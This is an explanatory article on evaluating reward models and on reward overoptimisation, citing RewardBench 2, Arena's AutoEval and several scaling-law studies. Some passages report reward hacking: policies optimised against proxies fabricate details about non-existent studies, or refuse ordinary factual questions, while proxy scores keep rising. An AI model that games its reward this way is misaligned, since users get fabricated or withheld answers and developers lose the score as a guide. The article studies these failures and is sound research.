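Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average in the published results, at 84.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from 2025 acting as a judge, averaged 79.5 percent. It was the best at maths, with 89.8 percent, and the worst of the leading group at Focus and Safety. The top reward model missed a third of the instruction-following questions, so filtering with it would probably let through many responses that ignore part of the request. CometKiwi's results were similarly uneven across translation directions.

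Few of the labels in RewardBench 2 are human preferences. Malik and colleagues checked the instruction-following responses with a program and verified every maths and safety example by hand. For factuality, they discarded the roughly 30 percent of examples where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not agree on which response was accurate, so the remaining examples are probably easier than average. Many of the bad responses also came from models instructed to insert subtle errors, and reward models detected these more easily than mistakes that models had made unprompted. A filter mostly has to catch unprompted mistakes, so its accuracy on facts is likely to be lower than the benchmark suggests.

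The Ties domain tests the size of the gaps between scores. A chatbot asked to name a colour of the rainbow can correctly answer "red" or "green". A good reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 1.0 and "brown" 0.8, the order is correct, but the gap between the two correct answers is ten times the gap between "green" and "brown". A filter with a threshold of 2.0 would then discard "green", a correct answer.

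The preference pairs used to train a reward model strongly affect what it can detect. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on two public datasets. The model trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7 percent on Focus and 62.9 on factuality, while the one trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3 and 74.3. Training on both datasets gave 88.9 and 73.3. Maths scores depended more on the base model, and reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 outscored some built on models ten times as large.

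The task is harder, and closer to filtering, when all the responses come from the same model, because a scorer can't rely on general differences in style and ability between chatbots. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four chatbots on benchmarks with checkable answers, then paired correct responses with incorrect ones from the same chatbot. Athene-RM-70B picked the correct response 79 percent of the time in competition mathematics, 68 percent in programming and 59 percent on graduate-level science questions. Its average over five benchmarks was 69 percent, the highest of any scorer they tested. Most of the other reward models averaged between 60 and 64 percent.

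### Ranking whole systems

In 2026 Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard once called Chatbot Arena, introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to estimate a new chatbot's position before enough people have voted on it. The reward model was trained on millions of pairwise votes but scores each response separately. Arena takes prompts and responses from its live comparisons, has the new chatbot answer the same prompts, and scores both answers.

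It then turns the difference in score into a fraction of a vote. The constant $c(x)$ cancels in this difference because both answers respond to the same prompt. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, as in the egg example, the higher-scoring answer gets 0.82 of a vote and the other gets 0.18. Arena combines these fractional votes with the human votes on other chatbots and computes the ranking in its usual way.

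To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to the chatbots released after that date. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 chatbots, AutoEval identified the better one over 90 percent of the time when their true scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. Even human votes can't distinguish chatbots less than 5 points apart.

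On the usual Arena scale, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, a chatbot with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4 percent of its comparisons. That advantage is too small to see in a handful of answers, but it shows up in the total over many thousands.

This is also why a scorer can rank systems well while misjudging many single responses. Suppose people prefer system B's answer to system A's 55 percent of the time, and a scorer agrees with them on 65 percent of comparisons whichever system they prefer. The scorer will then favour B in

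$$0.55\times0.65+0.45\times0.35=0.515$$

of the comparisons. B's lead has shrunk, but over 10,000 prompts the random variation in that share is only about 0.005, so B comes out ahead about 99.9 percent of the time. In the process the scorer disagrees with people about 3,500 times. A developer who used it to keep the better answer from each pair would have kept the wrong one in all 3,500 cases.

The calculation assumes that the errors don't favour either system. The baseline that prefers longer answers agreed with more of the individual votes than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (59.8 percent against 56.6), but its ranking of the 20 chatbots correlated with the human ranking at only 0.34, because its errors all favoured the chatbots that wrote the most. High agreement with human rankings of systems is therefore good evidence that a scorer has no strong bias for or against particular systems, but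 weak evidence about how well it scores single responses.

Arena is reporting on its own product. The prompts and voters in its test come from the platform that supplied the training data, so the result may not carry over to another company's users. Arena says its text reward model predicts votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5, but it gives no absolute accuracy for single comparisons. It also acknowledges that people's preferences drift over time, and a test on chatbots released since April covers only a few months of drift. Arena labels AutoEval scores as provisional until it has enough human votes to check them.

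Arena reports that the same method works for images. It trained a reward model for image generation on more than 3 million preference pairs and tested it on MMRB2, a public benchmark from Meta. The model scored more than 9 points higher than the next best text-to-image reward model that scores one image at a time. Because the benchmark is public, this test is somewhat more independent than the leaderboard test, but the comparison excludes models that evaluate both images together.

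### Predicting the quality of a trained model

The best way to evaluate a reward model for training is to train a language model with it and have people judge the result. This is expensive, but Frick and colleagues did it for nine reward models in 2024. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they paired the response it scored highest on every prompt with a randomly drawn one, and used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama to prefer the first. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes over six days.

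| Reward model | Agreement with votes (%) | Correlation with human ranking of systems | Agreement when the shorter answer won (%) | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 55.8 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 54.0 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 45.8 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 54.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 0.89 | 56.8 | 1189 |
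| None (original Llama) | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 54.7 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 54.5 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 | 52.4 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 62.7 | 1172 |

The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 38 points higher than the original, so it would beat the original about 55 percent of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. All nine reward models were popular and had done well on the first RewardBench, but those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after training.

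Agreement with individual votes predicted the outcome best, while correlation with the human ranking of systems barely predicted it. This fits Gehrmann's point that DPO can't rely on errors averaging out. The strongest measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the final scores, which rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that the policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

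With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures, so the best one will look somewhat better than it is. They caution that the result applies to one base model and one training method.

In later work, Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models on best-of-N. They generated 16 answers per question with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and had each reward model choose one. Across seven benchmarks, the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2. They had also tried stronger generators, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made little difference. A developer who filters a strong model's answers to easy questions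 may run into the same problem.

They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best result came from one that scored only 55.6. Three deliberately bad reward models, trained on data with reversed preferences, did worse, and the worst of them lowered the average to 38.0. In this experiment, accuracy on RewardBench 2 identified bad reward models but did not help to choose between decent ones.

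The reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores gave some of the poorest results in PPO. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.4 to 72.9 on the benchmark and were the best of the 17 at best-of-N, but PPO with them brought the policy to only 54.5 to 56.4. With two others, built on the policy's starting model but trained on preference pairs with different prompts, the policy reached 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy and be trained on similar prompts. They advise developers to copy a successful reward model's training recipe instead of downloading the finished model.

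This dependence on a shared base may be specific to PPO or to these models. In the 2024 experiment with DPO, the InternLM2-7B reward model improved a Llama policy by 26 points, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 itself made no difference. Peng and colleagues also succeeded across model families when they used WildReward, their reward model built on Qwen3, to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an online form of DPO, in which the policy generates new responses throughout training. The policy's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. ArmoRM has the higher score on the original RewardBench (90.4 against 86.0 for the larger WildReward), so that benchmark again failed to predict which reward model would train the better policy.

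When Peng and colleagues used WildReward to score responses generated once in advance, the average rose only to 58.6. The training method can therefore matter as much as the choice of scorer. Malik and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that results depend on both a reward model's accuracy and how widely its scores vary across one policy's responses.

### Whether the scores express the right confidence

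A reward model is calibrated if its Bradley-Terry probabilities match how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. When two scores differ by 1.5, for instance, people should prefer the higher-scoring response 82 percent of the time. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

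Peng and colleagues tested how well the gap between WildReward's scores for two responses predicts the chance that it ranks them correctly. Using pairs from RM-Bench, they fitted a scaling factor and an offset on half of the pairs to convert gaps into probabilities, then tested on the other half. The error was 2.76 percent for WildReward, against 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. The result shows that a larger gap reliably means a higher chance of a correct ranking, but a developer would need some labelled pairs to find the right conversion.

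The gaps between scores can also be used to set aside doubtful cases. When Peng and colleagues kept only the pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, on a scale from 1 to 4, accuracy rose to 87 percent on about half of the data. Since accuracy on all the pairs was below 80 percent, accuracy on the dropped half must have been roughly 70 percent. A developer could send those pairs to people or to a stronger model.

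Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, checked calibration for the reward models on RewardBench 2, leaving out Ties. They converted the four scores for each prompt into probabilities that each response is the best, using

$$P(i\text{ is best})=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}.$$

Reward models with higher accuracy tended to be better calibrated. This association was strongest in Focus and Safety, and weakest in maths and instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to accuracy in maths because one slip makes a calculation wrong, whereas a response can be partly off-topic.

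Calibration depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the reward model's choices unchanged but raises its confidence in the egg example from 82 to 95 percent. This kind of calibration also does not measure the level of the scores, because adding $c(x)$ to all four scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Testing whether scores can be compared across prompts requires a different test. Peng and colleagues collected 948 responses from real conversations, each followed by a user's reaction that a language model had classified as positive or negative. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction outscored one with a negative reaction, regardless of prompt. The reward model WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs.

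Of the tests in this section, this one comes closest to what a fixed threshold requires. But WildReward had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels came from the same collection of conversations and the same method of classifying reactions. The pairwise models might do relatively better if the test labels came from another source.

### What else the score rewards

Many reward models give higher scores to longer answers. The effect is clearest on comparisons where the voter chose the shorter answer. In the data from Frick and colleagues, Starling-RM-34B agreed with 39.2 percent of these votes, compared with 62.9 percent overall, and Athene-RM-70B agreed with 55.8 percent, compared with 66.6 percent overall. Some drop is reasonable, because people choose longer answers more often than not, and a model that has learned this will disagree with voters more often when they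 choose the shorter one. But agreement below 50 percent means that length outweighs whatever else the model has learned.

LLM judges have the same weakness, and its severity depends on the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgements matched 45.4 percent of these votes with AlpacaEval's prompt and 52.3 percent with Arena-Hard's. Changing a prompt takes much less work than retraining a reward model.

Whether a preference for length is an error depends on what the developer wants. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was the only scorer that did better when the shorter answer won than overall, and the chatbot trained with it finished last in the human vote. The InternLM2-7B model had the strongest preference for length of the nine, and its chatbot came third. Resisting length therefore did not help to please these voters. But length is a poor guide to correctness. On the pairs of right and wrong answers from the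 same chatbot, the baseline that picks the longer answer was correct only 46 percent of the time. A filter meant to remove mistakes should therefore not reward length, even if users like longer answers.

RM-Bench measures the influence of length and formatting more directly. Each pair contains a correct and an incorrect response. In the easy condition, the correct response is longer and more elaborate in style. In the normal condition, the styles match, and in the hard condition, the incorrect response is more elaborate in style. The table shows the accuracies that Peng and colleagues report.

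| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 44.4 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 89.8 | 76.6 | 51.4 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9 | 73.2 | 56.9 | 27.0 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 | 24.6 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5 | 78.4 | 69.7 | 13.8 |

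Two of these models do worse than guessing when the wrong answer looks better. One of them has 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not solve the problem. Training a policy to maximize the score can also amplify these biases.

Developers have tried to fix this through the training data. OffsetBias was trained on pairs designed to counter such biases, but its drop of 27 points is slightly larger than ArmoRM's. Peng and colleagues attribute WildReward's smaller drop to its training data, which includes users' complaints about answers that are long and wrong. WildReward also has a newer base model than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

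A reward model trained on users' reactions learns to score refusals low, because people often respond angrily when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find justified refusals and corrected about 572 of the 186,000 labels. With these corrections, the smaller WildReward model scored the refusal higher in 90.4 percent of the pairs where refusing was right, compared with 28.5 percent without them.

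The corrections also lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was right, from 97.0 percent to 72.0 percent. Depending on how 0.3 percent of the training data was labelled, a developer who filters with such a model would either discard far more useful answers or keep far more dangerous ones.

Reward models also favour text from the model family they were built on. Malik and colleagues collected eight chatbots' responses to 977 prompts and ranked them using reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. They compared ranks instead of scores because different reward models use different scales. Reward models from each family ranked that family's responses higher than the other reward models did. Because all the reward models ranked the same responses, differences in quality between the chatbots can't explain the result.

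The researchers call reward models' preference for text from their own model family slight, though it is statistically significant. It remained when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data. The data also had an effect, since reward models trained on Tulu's preference pairs, which include Tulu's own responses, scored Tulu's text higher. To reduce the problem in RewardBench 2, the researchers took responses from 20 different models. A developer who filters one model's output can't do that, and the reward model is often from the same family as the model that wrote the text. In that case, the preference raises every candidate's score. This hardly changes which response to a prompt scores highest, but it can push more responses over a fixed threshold.

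A single score also handles disagreement between people badly. Suppose 60 percent of users want a short answer and 40 percent want a detailed one. A Bradley-Terry model that fits their choices perfectly gives the short answer a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. The model is well calibrated, since it predicts that 60 percent will choose the short answer. But best-of-N will pick the short answer every time, so the other 40 percent will never get the detailed answer they want. Thies and colleagues describe the general problem that predictions can be right on average over groups, such as age groups, but wrong for each one.

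One proposed remedy, which Thies and colleagues attribute to Halpern and colleagues (2025), is to train several reward models together so that the share of models favouring a response matches the share of people who favour it. A filter could then keep a response that a sizeable minority of the models rates highly. Peng and colleagues instead varied the number of people who supplied the training data. With the same number of training examples, reward models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate on RM-Bench. Including more users helps the score reflect a broader public, but the model still ranks answers the same way for every user.

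## Experiments that optimise a reward score

Optimising a reward score produces new responses, whereas agreement tests use existing ones. To find out how good the new responses are, researchers optimise a score to different degrees and check the results with people or a stronger scorer.

### Summaries trained on human comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons from labellers who judged short summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers received detailed instructions and regular feedback. They agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used PPO with a KL penalty to optimise a summariser for the reward model's score.

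People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the posts' authors had written. They chose the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the reward-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries about 65 percent of the time.

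The study also compared the reward models with ROUGE, a word-overlap metric. On pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, ROUGE agreed with the labellers about 57 percent of the time. On pairs from the models trained on human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50 percent, which is chance, while the reward models still agreed with the labellers 62 percent of the time. When the researchers used each score to choose the best of N summaries and had people judge the chosen ones, quality peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

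Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of their reward model to train a series of policies with different KL penalties, so that some moved much further from the starting model than others. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually its predictions correlated negatively with people's preferences.

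One of the reward model's errors was visible before any optimisation. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it above the original only 62.6 percent of the time.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall in quality with human judgements would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human labellers. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and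 kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using only that proxy's score, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores as optimisation proceeded.

They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

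It is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. The gain in gold score over the original policy fitted one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both curves, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ how quickly errors reduce it. This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ 0.2, the best-of-N curve would peak at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples, and fall back to its starting level at $d=5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted their later results for up to 60,000 samples well.

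Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many new comparisons gave a much better result, but four passes through the same comparisons gave no better result than a single pass. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but the score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

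Independent Gaussian noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Such noise would make the proxy score overstate the improvement, but the gold score would keep rising. The fall must come from noise with a different distribution or from systematic errors. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training examples, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and a strongly optimised policy will keep lengthening its answers far past the point where that helps.

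The design can't detect errors in the gold model. If the gold model overrates confident answers, the proxies learn the same fault from its labels, and the gold score rises as the policy exploits it. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human ones, and both the gold and proxy models were built on GPT-3, so a proxy may match its gold model more closely than it would match people. The 2020 summaries remain important because people judged them. They show the same rise and fall, but with too few measurements to fit a curve.

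The reinforcement-learning curve also describes DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold score and found that the curve fit the results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

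In a newer experiment, the gold score mostly levels off. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxy reward models built on the same two model families, with a KL penalty throughout. The gold score was the average of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. After 600 training steps, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising.

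An average can stay flat while behaviour changes greatly. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about studies, towns and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 83 and 95 percent for the two policies before training. Policies trained against the Llama-based proxy rarely did this, but they left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. The two proxies were trained on the same pool of preference pairs, and both picked the better response in 79.8 percent of held-out pairs, so this difference could not have been predicted from their accuracy.

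### How much optimisation a dataset allows

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a preprint from September 2026. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean, so each further improvement requires many more draws. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses and gives no information about any others. If $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, then no policy can gain more than

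$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Below the point where the two terms are equal, a developer could gain by optimising further, but above it only more data can raise the limit. The law describes the highest gain available, but not how steeply quality falls when a developer optimises too far.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and they recorded the highest average gold score at any $N$. For the smallest proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 percent for $M$. The pattern held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

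If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the dataset 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise the gain by only 40 percent. But the evidence for this exact form is weaker than the fit suggests. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the two larger proxy sizes, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent of the variance for the smallest proxies and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

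The experiment also used 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found each peak with the gold score, so their curve shows what a developer could achieve by knowing exactly when to stop. They leave human labels and policy training to future work.

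### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Strong optimisation uses only part of what a reward model has learned. Once a policy writes decent answers, it gains little from the reward model's ability to tell terrible answers from bad ones.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much reward errors matter at different levels of quality. They assumed that the true quality of an unoptimised policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and applied the standard objective with a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward score and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With $\beta=0.1$, about 63 percent of its responses come from the top tenth of the unoptimised policy's responses by score.

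Under their formula, an accurate proxy raises average quality to 0.90. The average is only 0.002 lower if the proxy reverses the order of the worst half of the responses, but it falls to about 0.60 if the proxy reverses the order of the best half. The KL divergence from the starting model is 1.3 nats in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect the loss of quality.

The calculation assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always get the same score. It therefore covers only one kind of error and omits some of the best documented ones, such as a preference for length or formatting.

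Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the idea indirectly. In place of a reward model trained on preferences, they used rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by comparing two responses and adding criteria that told them apart. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the rubric scores and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of the finished Qwen3-8B. On medical questions, the trained model won 22.4 percent of the time when the pair used to refine the rubric came from a weaker Gemini model, 26.5 percent when it came from a stronger one, and 34.4 percent with four pairs from several strong models. Part of this gain may have come from better content in the stronger models' answers, which GPT-4.1 could turn into criteria, rather than from finer distinctions among the best answers.

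For best-of-N, the effect of the top responses follows from a short formula. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a preprint from October 2026, rank a policy's responses to a prompt by score and write each rank as a number $u$ from 0 to 1. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of responses at rank $u$, the average quality of the winner among N samples is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N\,u^{N-1}\,du.$$

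As N grows, the weight $Nu^{N-1}$ moves towards $u=1$. At N = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of responses by score. A reward model can therefore rank the other 99 percent well and still make best-of-N pick worse responses as N grows, if quality drops within the top 1 percent. If quality rises with score all the way to the top, drawing more samples never lowers the average quality of the winners.

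The effect of drawing more samples depends on how often the reward score contains very large errors. With Gaussian errors, which are rarely extreme, more samples keep improving the selected response. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, the improvement levels off. If extreme errors are common enough, an extremely high score mostly indicates a large error, and the selected response ends up no better than one picked at random. Even Gaussian errors can make the selected response worse than a random one if they vary most for bad responses.

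Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in the sets of 32 responses per prompt that Frick and colleagues had collected. They examined 13 reward models on five benchmarks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all on MBPP+, a benchmark of short programming tasks. With the InternLM2-7B reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave 17.1 percentage points fewer correct answers than choosing one at random. With the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, it gave 7.6 points fewer.

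These results suggest that failures at the highest scores are rare for N up to 32, but they don't cover larger N. In a separate test with 256 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, correctness did not reliably decline with any of four reward models when they received the question and answer in the usual format. When the researchers removed the question, correctness did decline with one of the models, peaking at N = 4 and falling 6 points by N = 256. The decline was no longer reliable when they kept the chat format and masked only the question's text, so the change of format may have contributed to it. A developer who scores generated data should therefore give the reward model its usual input format.

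Gui and colleagues also tested whether errors among the top responses predict where a limit on N will help. These errors predicted it with a score of 0.983, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but ranking accuracy over all the responses did about as well, at 0.972. Zhang and colleagues identified which errors matter most, but in this dataset the reward models that failed on the top responses mostly ranked poorly overall. The dataset measures whether answers are correct, so these results don't show whether the same holds for human preferences.

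### Word overlap as a reward for longer answers

The 2020 results suggested that ROUGE was a poor objective. Two 2025 studies tried word-overlap metrics again with modern language models and reached opposite conclusions.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, first tested BLEU on 889 prompts with human votes from Chatbot Arena. With five model-written references per prompt, the response with the higher BLEU score was the one people preferred 74.2 percent of the time. Two Skywork reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters reached 76.7 and 77.6 percent (the paper's introduction gives 75.6 for the larger one). These votes seem easier to predict than those Frick and colleagues used, since picking the longer response agreed with 65.1 percent of them. With one reference from a very small model, BLEU dropped to 60.9 percent, which is worse than picking the longer response. BLEU also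 did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions may share few words.

Chang and colleagues then trained three models on 5,000 prompts with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's score with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks in which language models judge the answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
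|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| 8B reward model as reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with the reward model scored 1.3 and 2.4 points higher than training with BLEU on the two Qwen models. On Llama, BLEU scored slightly higher than the reward model, but simple imitation beat both. Human evaluators judged the outputs of the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained models to be about equally good. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute.

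Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, compared four rewards for answers that averaged 185 words. ROUGE-L counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore compares the meanings of their words. PrefBERT, their own 150-million-parameter scorer, also grades an answer against a reference, and was trained on 19,000 human-style quality ratings. GRM-llama-3B is an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs and uses no reference. They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models with each reward and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5.

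| Training | 3B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 2.57 |
| ROUGE-L as reward | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore as reward | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| PrefBERT as reward | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| GRM-llama-3B as reward | 3.99 | 3.79 |

Here training on word overlap made both models worse than no training. The quality of the references probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because rewarding word overlap makes a model's answers more like the reference, which helps only if the reference is better than what the model already writes. Li and colleagues took their references from Reddit answers, an early OpenAI model and web documents. Imitating them lowered the models' scores by up to a full point, so by GPT-4's scoring the references must have been worse than the models' own answers. Chang and colleagues started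 from less polished models and used references that raised scores when the models imitated them.

PrefBERT and ROUGE-L use the same references, but training with PrefBERT produced much better models, so a scorer trained on ratings can use a mediocre reference without rewarding imitation of it. GRM-llama-3B did as well as PrefBERT with no reference, but the models trained with it tended to write long, wordy answers, and Li and colleagues suspect that this inflated the ratings GPT-4 gave them. In their human evaluation, people preferred answers from models trained with PrefBERT to answers from models trained with the traditional metrics.

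### Remedies and their measured effects

The KL penalty is the usual protection against overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues tried several strengths and found that a stronger penalty stopped the policy from moving away from the original model sooner, but did not change the gold score at any given distance from that model. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

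Wang and colleagues' results fit this account. With a very weak penalty of 0.001, the gold score ended training 0.067 standard deviations below its peak. With penalties of 0.01 and 0.05, it fell by at most 0.007. Each of these figures comes from a single run. The penalty thus prevented a decline in quality but did not remove the gap between the scores, since the runs in which 41 to 66 percent of the proxy gain was unmatched had a penalty of 0.005.

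Early stopping takes less computation because it shortens training, and it also preserves quality. In the run where the gold score peaked at step 370, stopping there would have saved more than a third of the computation. However, a developer needs a trustworthy second measure to recognise the peak. For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it. In the six combinations with bad top responses, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over always sampling 32 responses. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points. A softer selection rule did almost as well when applied to every combination, without checking which ones had bad top responses.

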